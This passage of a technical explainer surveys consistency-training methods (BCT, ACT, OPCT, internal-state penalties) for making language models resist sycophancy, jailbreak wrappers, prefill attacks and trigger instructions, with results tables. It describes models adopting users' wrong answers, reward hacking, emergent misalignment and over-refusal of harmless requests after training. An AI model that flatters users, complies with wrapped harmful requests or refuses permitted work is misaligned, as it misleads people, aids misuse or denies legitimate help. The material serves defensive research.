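Relaxing the penalty doesn't help when the pair is wrong or irrelevant. The classifier that recognises cats by the sofa they sit on can satisfy any of these penalties. Pairing two photographs of the same cat, one on a sofa and one on grass, would expose its reliance on the sofa.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's conditional variance penalty is built on this idea. It groups images that show the same object and have the same label, and adds to the loss

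λ · (1/m) Σⱼ Var(f(x) over the images in group j)

where m is the number of groups. For a group of two images with outputs a and b, the variance is (a − b)²/4, which is a pairing penalty. The assumption is that whatever differs within a group, such as pose, background or lighting, is irrelevant to the class. In one experiment, the task was to detect glasses in photographs of celebrities, and each group contained photographs of one person with the same label. With few training images, the penalty lowered the test error compared with training on the same photographs without the groups.

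The classifier should give different outputs for a photograph of someone wearing glasses and one of the same person without them, which is why the groups depend on the label as well as the person. Even two photographs with the same label may call for different outputs. If one is so blurred that the glasses are barely visible, the classifier should be less confident about it.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) applied pairing to text in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. They wanted a classifier of toxic comments to give the same score when one identity term replaces another, as in "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight". Their counterfactual logit pairing adds

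λ · Σₓ E[ |g(x) − g(x')| ]

where g is the logit for "toxic" and the average is over versions x' of the sentence x with a different identity term. If the two sentences have logits of 2 and −2, the pair contributes 4λ. They trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and found that the penalty reduced the differences between such sentences without harming the classifier's overall performance. Replacing every identity term with the same neutral token also worked.

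Some substitutions change the correct label. "That's so gay" is often an insult, while "That's so straight" usually isn't, and forcing their logits together would make the classifier miss the insult or flag the harmless sentence. Garg and colleagues therefore also applied the penalty only to comments labelled as non-toxic, where a substitution is less likely to remove an insult.

The size of an edit doesn't reliably show whether a classifier should give both versions the same answer. Tramèr and colleagues mention a 2019 project by Kaushik and colleagues in which people made the smallest edits that would change what a document meant. Like the identity-term pairs, these pairs differ by only a few words, but a good classifier should give the two documents in each pair different answers.

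## Consistency training in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary at each step. Its input is a prompt, so a perturbation adds text instead of shifting pixel values. Adding a user's mistaken opinion can lead the model to agree with it, a failure known as sycophancy. Adding a misleading framing, or jailbreak, can get the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

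In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures of invariance. They train a model to respond in the same way to a clean prompt and a wrapped one, which makes the same request with misleading text added. They compare two methods, one that acts on the model's answers and one on its internal activations.

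### Copying the clean answer

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024 to reduce sycophancy. It has three steps.

1. Give the model the clean prompt and record its answer.
2. Pair that answer with the wrapped prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded answer from the wrapped prompt, using cross-entropy on each token.

The clean side stays fixed because the model generates all the target answers before training starts. Suppose the answer is a single letter, and the model gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after the clean prompt but 0.3 and 0.7 after the wrapped one. If the targets are random samples from the clean probabilities, the average loss is 1.03. Of this, 0.50 is the entropy of the clean answer, which training can't change, and 0.53 is the KL divergence from the clean probabilities to the wrapped ones. BCT is therefore, on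 average, distillation at T = 1 with a fixed target.

A penalty on the logits would compare the scores of every token in the vocabulary. BCT uses only the token the model wrote, so it conveys the 80/20 split only over many samples. If the model always writes its most probable token, the target is a pseudo-label.

Irpan and colleagues require the targets to come from the model they are about to train. An older model's answers may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed. They may also be worse than the new model's own answers, in which case the new model learns to imitate a weaker one. Training on an older model's answers also doesn't make the new model consistent with itself.

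### Matching the activations

Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the network reads and updates at every token. It minimises the average over layers l and token positions t of

‖h(wrapped; θ) − h(clean; θ₀)‖²

where h is the residual stream at layer l and position t, θ are the current parameters and θ₀ are the parameters before training. A stop-gradient keeps the clean side fixed. The two prompts have different lengths, so ACT compares only the tokens in their longest shared ending. An attempt to match every position made training unstable.

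The idea came from an experiment in which Irpan and colleagues, without any training, copied a model's activations on the clean prompt into the same model while it processed the wrapped prompt. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations of a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

Like ALP, ACT uses a squared distance, but it compares activations instead of outputs. If the last layer's activations match at the final prompt token, the logits for the first answer token match too. Later tokens can still differ, because the model can attend to the added text as it generates them.

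In other respects, ACT requires more than agreement between answers. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its answers became more consistent, but the distance between its activations grew. This fits Wang and colleagues' objection to requiring constant internal representations.

### Results for sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested four open Gemma models and the May 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off. They trained on questions from three datasets (ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard) and tested on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. One baseline was fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the clean answer relative to the model's answer to the wrapped prompt. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer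 the user suggested.

| Model | Before training | Older model's answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

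BCT and ACT each improved the Gemma models by roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini was already fairly resistant, and only BCT clearly improved it. On MMLU questions that contained no suggestion, BCT changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. Training Gemini on the older model's answers lowered that accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, which is good evidence for using fresh targets.

The jailbreak data uses harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset. It includes only the pairs where the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two columns show how often jailbreaks succeeded on two test sets, and the last two show how often the model refused harmless requests that look harmful.

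| Training | ClearHarm, success | WildguardTest, success | XSTest, wrongly refused | WildJailbreak, wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 36.2% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |

BCT stopped most of the jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. The two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so the refusal rates are uncertain by nearly ten percentage points each way. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests with proper answers would reduce the refusals, but they didn't test this. Fresh targets had no consistent advantage here, probably because the older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was close enough to its successor to be a good teacher.

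ACT was much less reliable than BCT. It cut the success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% for Gemma 2 27B, but only from 76.4% to 56.3% for Gemma 3 27B. Using both methods together on Gemini was no better than using BCT alone.

The test jailbreaks included both kinds used in training and kinds that weren't, but Irpan and colleagues don't report results for the two groups separately. They also don't report an adaptive attack, in which the attacker adjusts its prompts to the trained model. The 2.9% is therefore a lower bound on a determined attacker's success rate, and it could be far too low, as the success rates of short attacks on ALP were.

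### Training on the model's own wrapped answers

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) argues that BCT makes models memorise the surface features of a fixed set of answers. Its alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), generates new answers throughout training.

1. The model being trained, the student, answers the wrapped prompt.
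2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the clean prompt and computes how probable each token of the student's answer would have been.
3. Training lowers the average of log q − log p over those tokens, where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's.

This average estimates KL(q ‖ p), which reverses the order used in BCT. Suppose the teacher would refuse with probability 0.999 and the student refuses only half the time. The divergence is 0.69 in BCT's order and 2.76 in OPCT's, because OPCT heavily penalises the student for giving answers that the teacher would almost never give. In an image classifier with two-way pairing, this order pulled the clean output strongly towards the perturbed one, but that cannot happen in OPCT because the teacher is frozen.

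On sycophancy, OPCT lowered the average rate at which three models adopted the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT lowered it to 11.2%. For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 HarmBench requests and tested on 100 others. The two methods differed little on fixed jailbreaks, with success rates of at most 4.1% for BCT and 1.1% for OPCT.

They then ran an adaptive attack, using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. Each attacking model had eight sessions of five attempts for each of 83 held-out requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

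| Model | Before training | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is the strongest robustness test in this line of work, and OPCT did very well on it. Han and colleagues give different averages for BCT in their abstract and main text, and neither matches these figures, so the size of BCT's disadvantage is less certain. The attacker also started from examples of the same role-play and scenario framings that the defended models had seen in training. Han and colleagues left out other families of jailbreak, such as disguising the request with a cipher, so the result covers new requests and new wordings more than new kinds of jailbreak.

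Jailbreak training affected other abilities more than the title suggests. The next table gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following precise instructions) after the training.

| Model and training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
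| Qwen3-4B, OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

OPCT usually preserved more capability than BCT did, but Qwen3-8B still lost about 20 points in science and mathematics. The gpt-oss-20b model trained with BCT could hardly perform any task, so its perfect score against the attacker is little evidence of robustness. A model can get that score by refusing every request, just as a constant function makes every pairing penalty zero.

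BCT itself may not have caused this collapse. Han and colleagues ran it for five to nine passes through their small training set, at ten times OPCT's learning rate, whereas Irpan and colleagues used a single pass.

### Penalties on other parts of the network

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two penalties on internal states. The first compares the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the clean and wrapped vectors. This equals half the squared distance between the vectors after each is scaled to length 1, so it has the same form as the relative matching of logits proposed in 2025. The second compares attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,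 a symmetric relative of KL. Both penalties take their clean values from the original model, which stays fixed.

The table averages sycophancy results over five models and prefill attack results over two. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The first column shows how much of the original effect of a user's hint remained after training. The second shows how often the models agreed with a user's stated views on topics such as politics and philosophy; 50% would mean no sycophancy. The last column shows how much a prefill raised compliance with harmful requests.

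| Training | Effect of hints remaining | Agreement with user's views | Effect of prefills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 44% |
| BCT | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| ACT | 4% | 80% | 65% |
| MLP states | 19% | 84% | 0% (with BCT added) |
| Attention weights | 1.9% | 84% | 41% |

The models learned to ignore hints on multiple-choice questions but still mostly agreed with the user's opinions, so robustness to one form of sycophancy transferred only weakly to the other.

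ACT and the attention penalty fail on prefills because a prefill comes after the prompt, and a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. The activations on the prompt are therefore identical with and without the prefill, so the penalty is zero for both methods however much the answers differ.

BCT did far worse on hints in the experiments of Gautam and colleagues than in those of Irpan and colleagues. It also failed on ordinary jailbreaks, where the average success rate on ClearHarm was 35% before training and 36% after. The attention penalty lowered the average to 27% but raised the rate for Qwen3-4B from 6% to 27%. Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on adapters for 500 steps in the jailbreak experiments, while Irpan and colleagues chose the best of several learning rates for each method. The strength of the training may therefore explain much of the disagreement, and neither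 result alone is enough to judge how good BCT is.

Several of their experiments tested wrappings that the models had not seen. In one experiment, biographical facts about a person led the model to adopt that person's identity. BCT on facts about one dictator stopped this for all 44 people tested, 43 of whom were not in the training data. But it also stopped harmless role-play as Einstein or Mozart, so the model may have learned to ignore more context than it should.

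In another experiment, a model fine-tuned on harmful data misbehaved mainly when a particular instruction from that training appeared in the prompt. Including the instruction made 29% to 40% of its answers misaligned. BCT reduced this to nearly zero, and paraphrases of the instruction triggered misbehaviour at most 4% of the time. The strongest general-purpose malicious prompt still partly worked on two of the three datasets.

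BCT could also worsen behaviour it was not meant to change. Gautam and colleagues used it to stop a model from giving distressed answers after a user had repeatedly rejected its earlier ones. BCT eliminated the distressed answers, whereas penalties on internal states made them more common on open-ended tasks. They then gave the BCT-trained model biographical facts about five people, most of them notorious for violence, and scored how well its answers matched human values, from 0 to 100. Training raised the score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after it. They suggest that the model had learned to cooperate with whatever the user seemed to want.

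Gautam and colleagues report no attacks that adapt to the trained models, so their figures, too, may understate what an attacker could do.

### What carries over from image classifiers

The margin condition still applies to each token. If the model always picks its most probable token, the clean and wrapped prompts produce identical answers as long as their logits differ by less than m/√2 at every step of the clean answer, where m is the top token's logit lead over the runner-up at that step. A single violation can be enough to make the answers diverge, and an early difference may turn a refusal into compliance.

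The region where the condition should hold is much harder to specify. Added text has no equivalent of the perturbation ball, and even a short addition can change the correct answer, as when a user's remark contains a real correction. People have to decide which additions are irrelevant, and the training data contain only the examples they thought of.

These methods also train on a sample of wrappings and don't search for the worst one. Keeping only jailbreaks that worked on the original model makes the sample harder, but the list doesn't change as the model improves. This approach is closer to training on noisy copies than to adversarial training. OPCT generates new answers during training but uses the same prompts throughout. Han and colleagues used their adaptive attacker only for testing.

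Copying a wrong clean answer is a more serious problem here than in ALP, because BCT, ACT and OPCT lack ALP's cross-entropy term on the true label, which opposes such copying. In one of Han and colleagues' training examples, the user suggests option D, which is wrong by design, but the model also chooses D after the clean prompt. The BCT target is therefore D, and training rewards the model for giving the answer it was supposed to resist.

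Irpan and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem with jailbreaks by discarding requests that the model answered even without a wrapper. This works when someone can recognise a bad answer to the unwrapped request. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani studied models in which they had deliberately induced one of four kinds of misbehaviour. Consistency training suppressed reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and emergent misalignment, where narrow harmful training leads to broad misbehaviour, but it amplified sycophancy. They explain that the training removes brittle behaviours and strengthens those that stay stable when the prompt changes. They recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training, by supervised training or human feedback, and testing the model for failures again afterwards.
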